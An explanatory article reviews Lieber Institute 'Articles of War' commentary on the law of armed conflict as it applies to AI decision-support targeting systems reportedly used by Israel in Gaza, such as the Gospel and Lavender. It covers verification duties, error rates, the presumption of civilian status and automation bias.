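# The Lieber Institute's Articles of War on AI decision support in targeting, including reported Israeli use in Gaza

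## The institute, the reported Israeli systems and the rules on targeting

In late 2023, journalists reported that the Israeli military was using artificial intelligence to find people and buildings to attack in Gaza. Lawyers and military officers have since argued over what the law of armed conflict requires of those who act on the targets such systems propose. This law, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how states and armed groups may fight. Part of the debate has appeared in Articles of War, an online publication of the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare at the United States Military Academy at West Point.

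These programs are AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and give people recommendations, such as possible targets, but do not carry out attacks themselves. Militaries have used simpler versions for decades, for instance to detect aircraft or calculate how far a plane can fly on its remaining fuel. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue that the long debate over autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention, has drawn attention away from these tools. They also caution that the word "support" assumes the systems help human decision-makers, which may not be the case.

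### The institute and its publication

Articles of War publishes commentary by military practitioners, academics and government experts on legal problems from current conflicts. Its title recalls the regulations that the Continental Congress adopted for its army in 1775. The editors also draw on the Lieber Code of 1863, which they regard as the first modern codification of the law of armed conflict. Francis Lieber wrote most of the code, and Abraham Lincoln issued it to Union soldiers during the American Civil War.

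Posts on Articles of War are not official positions, although the site belongs to a military academy. Under the standard disclaimer, the views are the author's own and do not necessarily reflect those of the academy, the Army or the Department of Defense, even when the author holds a West Point title. The editors do not endorse what they publish or select it to fit an agenda, and writing for the site does not make someone an affiliate of the institute.

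Four posts are the most relevant to the reported Israeli systems. *Algorithms of War* (24 January 2024), by Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, discusses military AI in the Gaza war. *Beyond the Headlines* (2 February 2024), by Tal Mimran, Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco, surveys the Israeli military's AI tools and calls for a legal review of such systems. *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (28 June 2024), by Michael Schmitt, a distinguished scholar at West Point, argues that the two best-known systems are not inherently unlawful and can help an army comply with the law. *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), by Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, is much more critical. It is part of a series on the military use of biometrics.

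The institute is also preparing the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a book-length practical guide for commanders, legal advisers and others involved in developing, fielding and using AI in war. Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project, and Klaudia Klonowska is its managing director. Drafting began on 15 January 2025, and the institute expects the work to continue into 2027. Partner institutions have held workshops on topics including naval operations, cyber operations and, in April 2026, state responsibility. The directors also plan to consult state representatives, although manuals of this kind are not binding on states.

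### From raw data to a strike

Outsiders know the Israeli systems mainly through two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister outlet, Local Call. The first, +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), drew on seven unnamed current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, along with Palestinian testimony and official statements. The second, Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), drew on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

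A strike planned in advance passes through several hands. As Schmitt describes the Israeli procedure, largely from the military's own statements, an analyst first assesses whether an object or person is a lawful target. At least one more senior intelligence officer then reviews that conclusion. A planning cell of operators, analysts and legal advisers considers whether and how to attack, including the weapon and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF's *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024) adds that an operational commander makes the final decision. (IDF stands for Israel Defense Forces.)

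The Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, is used near the start of this process for buildings and other objects. It combines intelligence from many datasets and suggests to an analyst which structures may have a military use. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the suggestions include the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the two main armed groups in Gaza. The system appeals to the military because it is fast. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based target centre produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021.

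Lavender also works early in the chain, but on people. It reportedly gives each resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it becomes a potential target. In a September 2024 question-and-answer document, Human Rights Watch said the technique was probably "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give an algorithm the records of a small group whom the military already believes to be militants and of a much larger population whose status is unknown. The algorithm looks for traits common in the small group and ranks everyone else by how closely they resemble it.

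Human Rights Watch based this on a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who described a tool for "finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or a system built on the same technology. A 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, gives examples of what might raise a score, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though many civilians in a war zone do both. The threshold matters just as much, because an officer who lowers it adds people to the list without learning anything new about them.

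The military uses Where's Daddy after a person has been marked as a target. It tracks mobile phones and alerts operators when that person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. The alert indicates only location, so it cannot correct an earlier mistake about whether the person is a fighter.

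A fourth system, Fire Factory, helps plan attacks. According to Mimran and colleagues, it calculates ammunition needs, proposes timings, and prioritises and allocates targets.

### Three contested numbers

Abraham reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Some later writers state the figure more strongly; Andersin, for example, gives it as "at least" 37,000 target recommendations. The figure alone does not show that Lavender marked too many people. Schmitt puts the strength of Hamas's armed wing at 30,000 to 40,000 when the war began, with a few thousand more fighters in Islamic Jihad. A list of 37,000 could therefore consist mostly of real members, but it could also include thousands of people who belonged to neither group.

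The reported error rate of about ten percent is relevant to that question. According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender targets about two weeks into the war. They judged that the system had identified Hamas affiliation correctly in 90 percent of cases, and the army then gave officers sweeping approval to use its lists. A ten percent error rate across all 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

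That multiplication is only a rough guide. An error rate measured at one threshold may not hold at another, and the checkers' accuracy was limited by their definition of a Hamas operative. Andersin cites reports that the military loosened that definition so that police and civil defence workers counted as members. Even a correct classification could lead to a strike on the wrong person. One of Abraham's sources, quoted by Common Dreams, said that a target might give his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and that the strike would then hit the new holder at home with his family. No one outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 it later attacked. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military had used the tools, or how far it had combined them with other intelligence.

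The third number is 20 seconds, which one officer told Abraham was roughly the time he gave each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. The sources said officers had no obligation to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. The figure is one officer's account of his own routine, not a measured average, but it still matters because the other officers also described relying heavily on the system during those weeks.

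The pace of the bombing makes hurried review plausible. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, and +972 Magazine compared this with at most 6,231 in the whole 51-day war of 2014. For the opening days, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), used military announcements to put the number at 3,600 in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour. +972 Magazine cited a lower official total of 2,687 for the first five days, which is still more than 20 an hour. But analysts had prepared some of those targets before the war, and neither count separates the targets that software suggested from the rest.

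### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military denies that software chooses whom to kill. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. In its June 2024 statement, it said that neither a suggestion from the Gospel nor a person's presence in the Lavender database can ever be the sole basis for identifying a target. According to the military, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result before the target goes to the people who plan and approve strikes. It also says the tools make this work more precise and less prone to error.

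Some of the military's account fits poorly with what Israeli officials had said earlier. In November 2023 the military's spokesperson promoted the Gospel as a way to use "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The Unit 8200 presentation described machine learning that rates people by their suspected links to militants, which is hard to distinguish from the prediction the military later denied. Human Rights Watch left open the possibility that the officer was describing another tool built on the same technology as Lavender. In that case the military could still be right that Lavender itself is only a database, but its broader denial of using any AI system of this kind would remain hard to reconcile with the presentation.

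The disagreement over facts also affects the legal debate. Schmitt treats Lavender as a searchable database with no predictive function, while Andersin treats it as a system that scores a population and generates recommendations. Schmitt acknowledges that he had no first-hand information about how the military used either system and that he assessed them in the abstract.

Elliott suggests that both accounts may be largely true, with the military describing how the tools and procedures are meant to work and the anonymous officers describing what happened under pressure in the first weeks. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. In a reply to the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too much and had misunderstood how targeting works. Cox added that the law does not require a lawyer to check every target file.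 The warning about sources is fair, but the official account still has a gap, because a written rule that analysts must verify targets does not show how carefully they did so in October 2023.

Later disclosures have narrowed that gap only a little. The military updated its June 2024 statement on 19 October 2026, and the current version includes questions and answers that repeat the central claim that people identify the targets and a commander approves the attack. It gives no error rate, scoring threshold or typical review time. The use of such technology has also spread. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* (2026), the commander of the military's Matzpen unit described shared digital systems linking headquarters with soldiers, pilots and ships during the later fighting in Iran and Lebanon.

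Critics have added testimony and analysis. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor showed *Naza*, a documentary based on soldiers' accounts and named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, at the Venice film festival. The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper that June on Lavender and the law. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they stressed that Lavender sits early in the chain and feeds the systems that schedule attacks. In November Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argued that the tools made possible killing on a scale that the army's older procedures could not have sustained. He cited the more than 72,000 deaths that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded by February 2026. That total covers the whole war, and nobody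 has established what share of it followed from software recommendations.

### The rules on targeting

The main treaty rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to it, but both are bound by customary international law, the rules that arise from general practice that states accept as legally required. The basic rules of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions are all customary.

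Distinction means that an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and other lawful military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 sets out this rule, and Articles 51 and 52 apply it to people and objects. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Schmitt notes that Israel and the United States both accept this definition as customary law. Members of organised armed groups and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities are also lawful targets. A fighter can therefore remain a lawful target while asleep at home, but civilian relatives in the house are still protected.

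The proportionality rule, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57, makes an attack unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker expected beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation, and a reckless decision is not excused because fewer civilians died than expected. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that general directives such as "Collateral Damage 5" authorised striking any target if the strike was expected to kill five civilians or fewer, but the IDF maintains that its procedures require a separate assessment for each strike and forbid approval by category.

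Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to spare civilians. These include choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, giving effective advance warning where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The first precaution listed, in Article 57(2)(a)(i), requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the proposed target is lawful. For a name from Lavender, that means establishing whether the person is a fighter, which checking the person's sex cannot do.

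## Verifying a target that software has proposed

Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not state how sure the attacker must be. Intelligence about an enemy who does not wear uniforms is rarely conclusive, and a score from software is also uncertain evidence.

### How much doubt the law allows

Additional Protocol I has two provisions on doubt. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that they are not being used for military action.

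In Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), Schmitt accepts Article 50(1) as customary law but argues that its drafters never meant doubt alone to bar an attack, and that states have never fought as if it did. The literal reading he rejects would forbid nearly every attack on a fighter in civilian clothes, because some doubt almost always remains.

In the Galić judgment of 2003, a trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. This is a form of the reasonable commander standard, under which the test is whether a reasonable commander with the information available at the time could have made the same decision. The standard protects a careful officer who turns out to be wrong, but not one who could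 easily have found out more and did not try.

Militaries have described the necessary confidence in various ways, including "reasonable certainty" in American rules for Iraq and "near certainty" for US counterterrorism strikes. Schmitt doubts that any single threshold can work. In 2019 he and Mike Schauss, an American lieutenant colonel, proposed a sliding scale, under which an attacker may accept more uncertainty as the value of the target rises and less as the harm from a mistake grows. The attacker should also discount the target's value for the chance that the identification is wrong, that the attack will fail, or that it will succeed and achieve little. Urgency also affects how much uncertainty is acceptable. A patrol that sees someone carrying digging tools beside a road has little time to find out whether the person is about to bury a bomb or is on the way to a building site.

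The 20-second checks of Lavender's targets reportedly concerned junior militants, whose deaths would usually bring less advantage than a senior commander's. A strike on a family home also endangers many civilians if the identification is wrong. On this scale, both facts increase the certainty required, which is hard to reconcile with such brief checks.

### The American manual's change of position

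In July 2023, the US Defense Department changed how its Law of War Manual, the main legal guidance for American forces, treats doubt about whether a target is protected. The earlier version stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" in customary law, as the legal website Lawfare noted. Under the revised section, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department's announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes this as a legal duty.

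The revision still allows commanders to attack in cases of doubt if they act in good faith on the available information, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. The main change is that a commander who knows nothing about a man in a house must start by treating the man as a civilian and the house as a civilian object, until evidence indicates otherwise.

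Some military lawyers disliked the change. In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, August 2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts recalled that the department had earlier rejected a presumption because soldiers might hesitate and fighters might exploit the rule by mixing with civilians, putting civilians in more danger. Another Articles of War post, *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, welcomed the revisions overall, except for this one. Both posts point out that Additional Protocol I uses different words for people and for objects. Schmitt concedes that the word "presumption" could make troops too cautious, but hopes training will prevent this.

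The manual does not bind Israel, but it shows how one major military reads customary law. Under its wording, the question for Lavender is whether a high score "indicates" that someone is a fighter. A score can count as evidence, but its weight depends on how often such scores are wrong and on what else the analyst examines.

### Schmitt's case for the tools

In his June 2024 Articles of War post on the two systems, Schmitt first describes how he understands analysts to use them. The Gospel links information from sources such as satellite images, phone intercepts and informants' reports, and analysts can apparently open the raw intelligence behind a suggestion. With Lavender, the analyst already has a suspect. In Schmitt's example, the military intercepts a call about a future rocket attack, and an analyst who wants to know whether the phone's owner is a fighter uses Lavender to retrieve everything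 the military has collected on that person.

On the rule of distinction, Schmitt argues that modern armies collect more information than people can sort, and that overlooked or misrouted intelligence contributes to mistaken strikes. He thinks software that finds the relevant reports and replaces stale ones should reduce those mistakes and give analysts more time for each case. One objection is that filtering narrows what the analyst sees. Schmitt replies that the material removed appears irrelevant, but adds that the benefit depends on the accuracy of the process behind the output.

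He argues more boldly that if a tool gives the analyst all the available information about a target, failing to use it could, in some circumstances, itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. His claim about proportionality is more limited. Neither system estimates civilian harm, but knowing which part of a building fighters use may help planners choose a weapon that spares the rest.

Schmitt also argues that criticism of 20-second reviews takes the figure somewhat out of context, because reviewing Lavender's output is only one step in a longer process and an analyst can verify some targets, such as a rocket launcher, very quickly. But he adds that verifying a suspected civilian participant who is not currently in a firefight takes far more effort. A suspected militant at home with his family is much closer to that case than to the rocket launcher. Schmitt's argument therefore holds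 only if someone properly examined the man's status at another step. The Israeli military and Abraham's sources disagree about whether that happened, and Schmitt calls reports that analysts accepted the output without further assessment "especially troubling".

Schmitt describes an analyst using Lavender to test an existing suspicion, but in Abraham's report the suspicion comes from Lavender's list. Schmitt's conclusion that the systems are not inherently unlawful holds whichever account is right, since even a list produced by mass scoring could be the start of a careful investigation. His expectation that they will improve compliance depends much more on the military's account being right.

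### Andersin's case against them

In her 2025 Articles of War post, Andersin uses press reports to identify points where mistakes could enter. One is the definition of a target, because software trained on labelled examples learns whatever category its trainers gave it. If they counted police officers and civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, the software would search for more people like them, although both groups are normally civilians.

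Later checks may not catch this kind of mistake. An analyst may correctly confirm that a man belongs to the civil defence, but that does not make him a lawful target. For this reason, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the stages of targeting, in which people decide which groups they may lawfully attack, sort individuals into those groups, and then find and identify the individual they mean to strike. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage because a failure at any of them can kill a civilian. The 1999 NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a failure of identification. Nobody had judged the embassy to be a military objective, but the attackers mistook it for a different building.

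Facial recognition can cause the same kind of error with people. Israeli forces reportedly scanned the faces of displaced Palestinians at checkpoints, and the New York Times reported that Unit 8200 used tools such as Google Photos to pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. Poor light, movement and awkward angles make false matches more likely. Andersin cites whistleblowers who said the technology had flagged civilians as wanted militants, which led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. Even a correct match identifies a person without showing whether he is a civilian, or a fighter whom the law protects because he is wounded or has surrendered. However, Andersin does not establish that these matches reached Lavender, and the harm the whistleblowers described was detention, not a strike.

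She writes that even occasional use of a check that confirmed only that a target was male "cannot, under any circumstances, constitute legal compliance" with the principle of distinction. That conclusion is hard to dispute, because the great majority of men in Gaza are not fighters. Whether Israeli officers broke the law in this way depends on whether the reports are true and whether anyone made a further check.

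Other conclusions in the post are conditional in the same way. One of Abraham's sources said there was no mechanism to detect the system's mistakes. Andersin argues that if this is correct and civilian deaths were foreseeable, it was unlawful to keep using the system without safeguards. Her findings about Israeli conduct depend on the anonymous officers being right, unlike her general warnings about loose labels and poor images. Schmitt could accept many of these conditional conclusions, since he agrees that an army can use the tools unlawfully. He and Andersin disagree more about what probably happened than about what the law requires.

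### What a ten percent error rate means

The figure of 3,700 wrongly marked people comes from reading ten percent as the share of Lavender's flags that were wrong. This reading is natural because, according to Informed Comment (2024), the army checked a sample of targets that the system had already generated.

"Error rate" can also mean the share of non-members whom a system wrongly flags, and the two rates differ widely when members are rare. In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 are members of an armed group. A system that flags 90 percent of the members and 10 percent of everyone else produces 27,000 correct flags and 97,000 wrong ones. Of the 124,000 people flagged, 78 percent are not members, even though the system classifies 90 percent of each group correctly.

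If the reported figures are roughly right, Lavender cannot have wrongly flagged ten percent of non-members, because its list would have been far longer. Among Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, 3,700 wrong flags would mean that the system flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of non-members. A briefing could therefore give the error rate as ten percent of the people on the list or as less than 0.2 percent of non-members, and a commander would need to know which.

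The threshold for a match also affects the result. In an example from Wolf, 99 percent of people who show every trait the software looks for are members of the enemy group, but only half of all members show every trait. An army that requires a full match will miss half of the members. If it accepts people with 90 percent of the traits, it will find more members but also wrongly flag more civilians.

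Neither the 3,700 nor the 78 percent is enough to determine whether the resulting attacks are lawful, because a flag is only a proposal. If analysts removed 99 percent of the wrong flags from the hypothetical list, 970 people would remain wrongly marked. If the analysts checking Lavender's list removed none, all 3,700 would remain, and Lavender would put more civilians in danger despite its much lower error rate. Checking only a target's sex is not much better than removing none, since every wrongly flagged man stays on the list.

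Wolf argues that relying on a system with an extremely high rate of uncorrected false identifications may amount to an indiscriminate attack. At lower error rates, the legal question is whether another check is feasible, which means weighing the civilians it would save against the delay, the extra staff and the fighters it would miss. Halving the error rate saves many more people when two in ten identifications are wrong than when one in a hundred is. A low average error rate cannot replace an assessment of the particular person, because the commander needs reasonable grounds for each attack.

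### Care over the data

The duty to verify binds those who plan or decide on an attack. But some of the errors described above begin much earlier, when engineers choose labels and analysts fill databases. Asaf Lubin argued in *Algorithms of Care*, published in Articles of War in February 2024, that Article 57(1) covers this work. The article requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, a wider category than attacks. Lubin argued that this category includes intelligence gathering and data management closely enough connected to combat, whether done by soldiers, civilian agencies or contractors, in peacetime as well as in war.

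One of Lubin's examples is the target bank, a store of records that militaries prepare for possible air strikes. A building that held weapons when an analyst recorded it may since have become a kindergarten, so someone must keep checking. Lubin compares this with the European Union's data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and up to date. He would use the duty of constant care to bring other data protection principles into the law of armed conflict. For systems like the Gospel, that duty would begin at the design stage, with how the military collects and manages the underlying data.

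Lubin considers the duty of constant care "definitively" part of customary law, relying on the Yugoslavia tribunal's Kupreškić judgment, which found no state that appeared to dispute it. But the post also quotes Schmitt, who considers the duty's customary status an open question and its meaning in concrete situations uncertain. Lubin shares the concern about vagueness and presents the duty as a stopgap until states write clearer rules.

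Much of this uncertainty matters more for Lubin's broader claims, such as protection for civilians' privacy, than for the accuracy of target data. Wolf reads the ordinary duty to verify as already applying at every stage. An expert committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign likewise concluded that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets.

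Software might do some of this work better than people. It could compare new drone footage with thousands of old records and alert an analyst that children now enter a building marked as a weapons store. Andersin accepts that militaries can design and use AI decision-support systems to reduce civilian harm, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why such systems must make more false identifications than people. But outsiders cannot tell whether verification improved, because they lack error rates for Israeli analysts working with and without the tools. Shehabi and Lubin similarly argue in Articles of War's *Algorithms of War* (2024) that independent observers can assess the reasonableness of intelligence tools only from a public record.

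### When the identification is correct

Even if every check works and the man is a fighter, a strike on his home can still be unlawful if the expected harm to his family and neighbours is excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage would differ between a senior commander and a junior member, so a strike on one could be proportionate and a strike on the other excessive, even if they lived in identical flats with the same number of relatives.

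The attacker must also consider whether another time or place would put fewer civilians at risk. Wolf observes that attacking people when they reach home would appear to maximise civilian harm. Andersin argues that a system set up to make such strikes easier may be inconsistent with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Her argument depends on reports that officers used Where's Daddy alerts as a cue to bomb, because a commander could also use the same alert as a reason to wait until the target left.

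Critics also worry that numbers can distort a commander's judgment. A confidence score may indicate how likely a man is to be a member, but it doesn't measure the value of killing him or show who else is nearby. Andersin warns of anchoring, in which an initial figure has too much influence on later decisions. A misleadingly high score could make a commander less willing to question the recommendation.

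Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, traces the problem to military practices that predate current AI. One was the American "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher-level approval. The value was not meant to define what was lawful, but Dorsey argues that such a figure can come to seem like an acceptable number of deaths, and that AI systems could strengthen this habit by producing estimates faster and for more targets.

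If, as Schmitt writes, neither the Gospel nor Lavender estimates civilian harm, this criticism applies to them only indirectly. It applies more directly to software that does, and to standing permissions like the "Collateral Damage 5" directive that +972 Magazine's source described. Dorsey accepts that estimates can inform a commander, and a good estimate may help planners notice civilians they would otherwise have missed. But a commander who learns that a strike will probably kill no more than five civilians must still judge whether that harm would be excessive, as it may be when the target is a junior militant.

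## Human judgment and automation bias

Commanders have always relied on other people's work to judge targets. When software does part of that work, critics doubt that a commander's approval still counts as a judgment. They argue that the law of armed conflict requires people to make certain decisions about attacks, and that a person who approves an unexplained recommendation within seconds has not made such a decision. On this view, an army cannot prove it obeyed the law merely by showing that someone approved each strike. This matters in the Israeli case because the military answers its critics largely by pointing to the people who examine and approve its targets.

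### Whether the law requires a person

The treaties mostly address states and rarely mention an individual decision-maker. In *Deciding with AI Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy cites Article 57 as one of the few clear exceptions, because it refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Greipl writes that experts widely assume people make the legally important decisions under the other rules too, although those rules seldom specify this. The assumption is reasonable, because a duty to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage makes little sense without a person to carry it out.

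Article 57 does not require a person at every step, however. An army may let software sort intercepts or rank names, as long as the people who plan or decide on the attack still carry out their own duties. No treaty sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, and a fixed minimum would be hard to reconcile with Schmitt's point that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly.

Diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but states may not mean the same thing by it. According to *Command Responsibility* (2021), a law journal article, the United States and others may take it to require measures that carry out the commander's intent and preserve human judgment over the use of force. States more wary of autonomous weapons may take it to require direct human control of the weapon's every action.

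A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons ended its ten-year mandate in 2026 with a final report that, according to a post on Articles of War, does little more than repeat existing law. Another post that year, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, said the war in Ukraine had left the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead", but that commanders remain responsible for their operations. That post concerns drone autonomy, which raises harder questions than software that only proposes targets.

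The critics are therefore right that someone must verify the target and weigh the expected harm to civilians, but that person need not be the last one to approve the strike.

### What a quick approval is worth

A general who approves a strike after a one-minute briefing may be relying on an analyst who spent a week on the file. Armies could not function without this kind of delegation, and it is lawful if the analyst did the work properly. Critics who call a quick approval defective must show either that nobody else in the chain made the judgment or that relying on software is different from relying on an analyst.

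Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin argued in Articles of War in January 2024 that there is such a difference. They wrote before the Lavender report, so their examples are the Gospel and the Alchemist, which sends alerts about possible threats to unit commanders' tablets. The outputs of such systems rest on statistical correlations that the decision-maker understands only in part, if at all. If an informant reports seeing rockets in a building, a commander can ask where the informant stood and whether the informant's earlier reports proved true, but a correlation between thousands of data points is much harder to question.

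Shehabi and Lubin accept that a human is always in the loop, but they ask what that person's supervision adds. They worry about the erosion of moral agency, roughly a person's capacity to recognise a choice as their own and take responsibility for it. They draw on Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who attribute part of this erosion to routine. An officer who approves one target after another has less and less to decide, and the procedure obscures that each approval may kill someone.

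Shehabi and Lubin's post also supports a reply to their argument, because it says that commanders already had a poor grasp of how traditional intelligence was produced. If partial understanding were enough to invalidate a judgment, the judgments behind many strikes before AI would be invalid too. Shehabi and Lubin must then be claiming that AI makes an old problem worse, which is plausible but harder to turn into a legal rule. Moral agency is also not a legal test. Under the reasonable commander standard, a decision is judged by whether the available information supported it, so an officer numbed by routine can still approve a lawful strike.

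The argument is much stronger when the officer has only the system's recommendation. Then the officer's only reason to believe that a particular man is a fighter is that the system is usually right. If no analyst has examined the man's case either, nobody has made the judgment that Article 57 requires.

Mimran, Pacholska, Dahan and Trabucco gave a different account in Articles of War a week after Shehabi and Lubin. They describe the Gospel as neither a weapon nor a decision-making system, since commanders may disregard its recommendations and an Israeli commander must authorise every target. In their view, human involvement can prevent errors, make decisions more legitimate to the public and keep someone accountable. But they acknowledge that the speed and volume of decisions strain people's capacity, and that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting. They want armies to address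 this bias when training troops to use these tools.

That concession weakens the reply, because a right to reject recommendations protects civilians only if officers use it. It would help to know how often they do, but a low rejection rate could mean either that the software was accurate or that officers accepted whatever it proposed. An army could learn more by slipping recommendations it knows to be false into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch.

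### Where the experts divide

*AI-Based Targeting in Gaza*, published in Articles of War in June 2024 by Klaudia Klonowska, who now manages the Lieber Institute's AI manual, reviewed the experts' responses. Much of the disagreement was about time. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued that nobody can take the required precautions without time to "delve deep into the target", whether or not the army uses AI. Elliott found it implausible that officers could make well-informed and dispassionate legal decisions at the reported pace amid national trauma and fury. Mimran and Dahan answered by pointing to the separate reviews that follow the software's suggestion.

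These experts were partly discussing different things. Mimran and Dahan had the whole official procedure in mind, while Elliott was responding to the 20-second checks one officer described. Klonowska points out that the Israeli military had not disclosed how long its reviews took, which made both readings possible.

Checking all 37,000 people on Lavender's reported list for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so five officers could finish in roughly a week of eight-hour shifts. At half an hour per person, they would need more than a year. This calculation is only illustrative, because the short checks were reported for some targets and not for the whole list, but it shows how strongly a long list pushes an army towards brief reviews. The law does not oblige an army to attack everyone on a list, so an army short of reviewers can attack fewer people instead of shortening the checks.

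The experts also disagree about whether the technology itself is the problem. Renic and Schwarz argue that targeting systems built for speed and scale will "forever make difficult" the exercise of restraint. Klonowska argues that a rapid stream of recommendations makes people feel they should not ignore them. Georgia Hinds and Ruben Stewart warn that faster decisions add to the risk to civilians, and they recommend "tactical patience". The word "forever" overstates the evidence, because a commander could use the hours that software saves to examine fewer targets more carefully, as Schmitt hopes. But a commander under orders to keep up the pace of bombing has little reason to do so.

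Klonowska warns against romanticising either human judgment or machines. People who trust human judgment tend to overlook human biases and a long history of human violence, while those who prefer machines forget that equally fallible people design them. In the Gaza debate, then, neither the presence of an officer nor the use of an algorithm is evidence of care in targeting.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

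Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Suppose software marks a man as a fighter, but his file contains a reliable report that he is a paramedic. An officer who reads the report and still accepts the label because it came from the system shows automation bias.

The anchoring that Andersin warned about differs from automation bias because the first number could just as easily come from a colleague. An officer who sees a score of 90 out of 100 and then reads weak evidence may settle on 75, but would have settled on 40 without seeing the score.

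The officer may also never see the report about the paramedic, because the software ranked it as irrelevant. An analysis on the military affairs website War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias. People with automation bias give the wrong weight to options they can see, whereas in the triage trap they never see some of the options. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, similarly warns that a machine can narrow a person's choices by selecting options before human review begins.

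The remedies differ too. More time may help an officer who trusts the software too much. Hiding the score until the officer has formed a view may reduce anchoring. Neither remedy will reveal a report that the software has filtered out, so the officer also needs access to the raw intelligence and a reason to search it. For this reason, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that a human veto over a specific strike comes far too late in the process.

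Experiments have found automation bias in tasks that resemble targeting. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked more than 500 people to act as drone operators. Participants briefly saw images labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one without its label and decide whether to fire. They could change their answer after receiving advice from a robot. Although the advice was random, participants reversed their decision in most cases when the advice contradicted it. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

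The participants were not trained analysts and had no intelligence file to consult, so these percentages cannot be applied to Gaza. But the result shows that being free to overrule a machine is weak protection against its errors when people are unsure of what they saw. An officer with 20 seconds and no duty to open the raw intelligence is in a similar position.

Knowledge of AI also affects how much people trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This supports Mimran and colleagues' call for training, but it also suggests that a short introductory course could make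 soldiers more trusting of AI.

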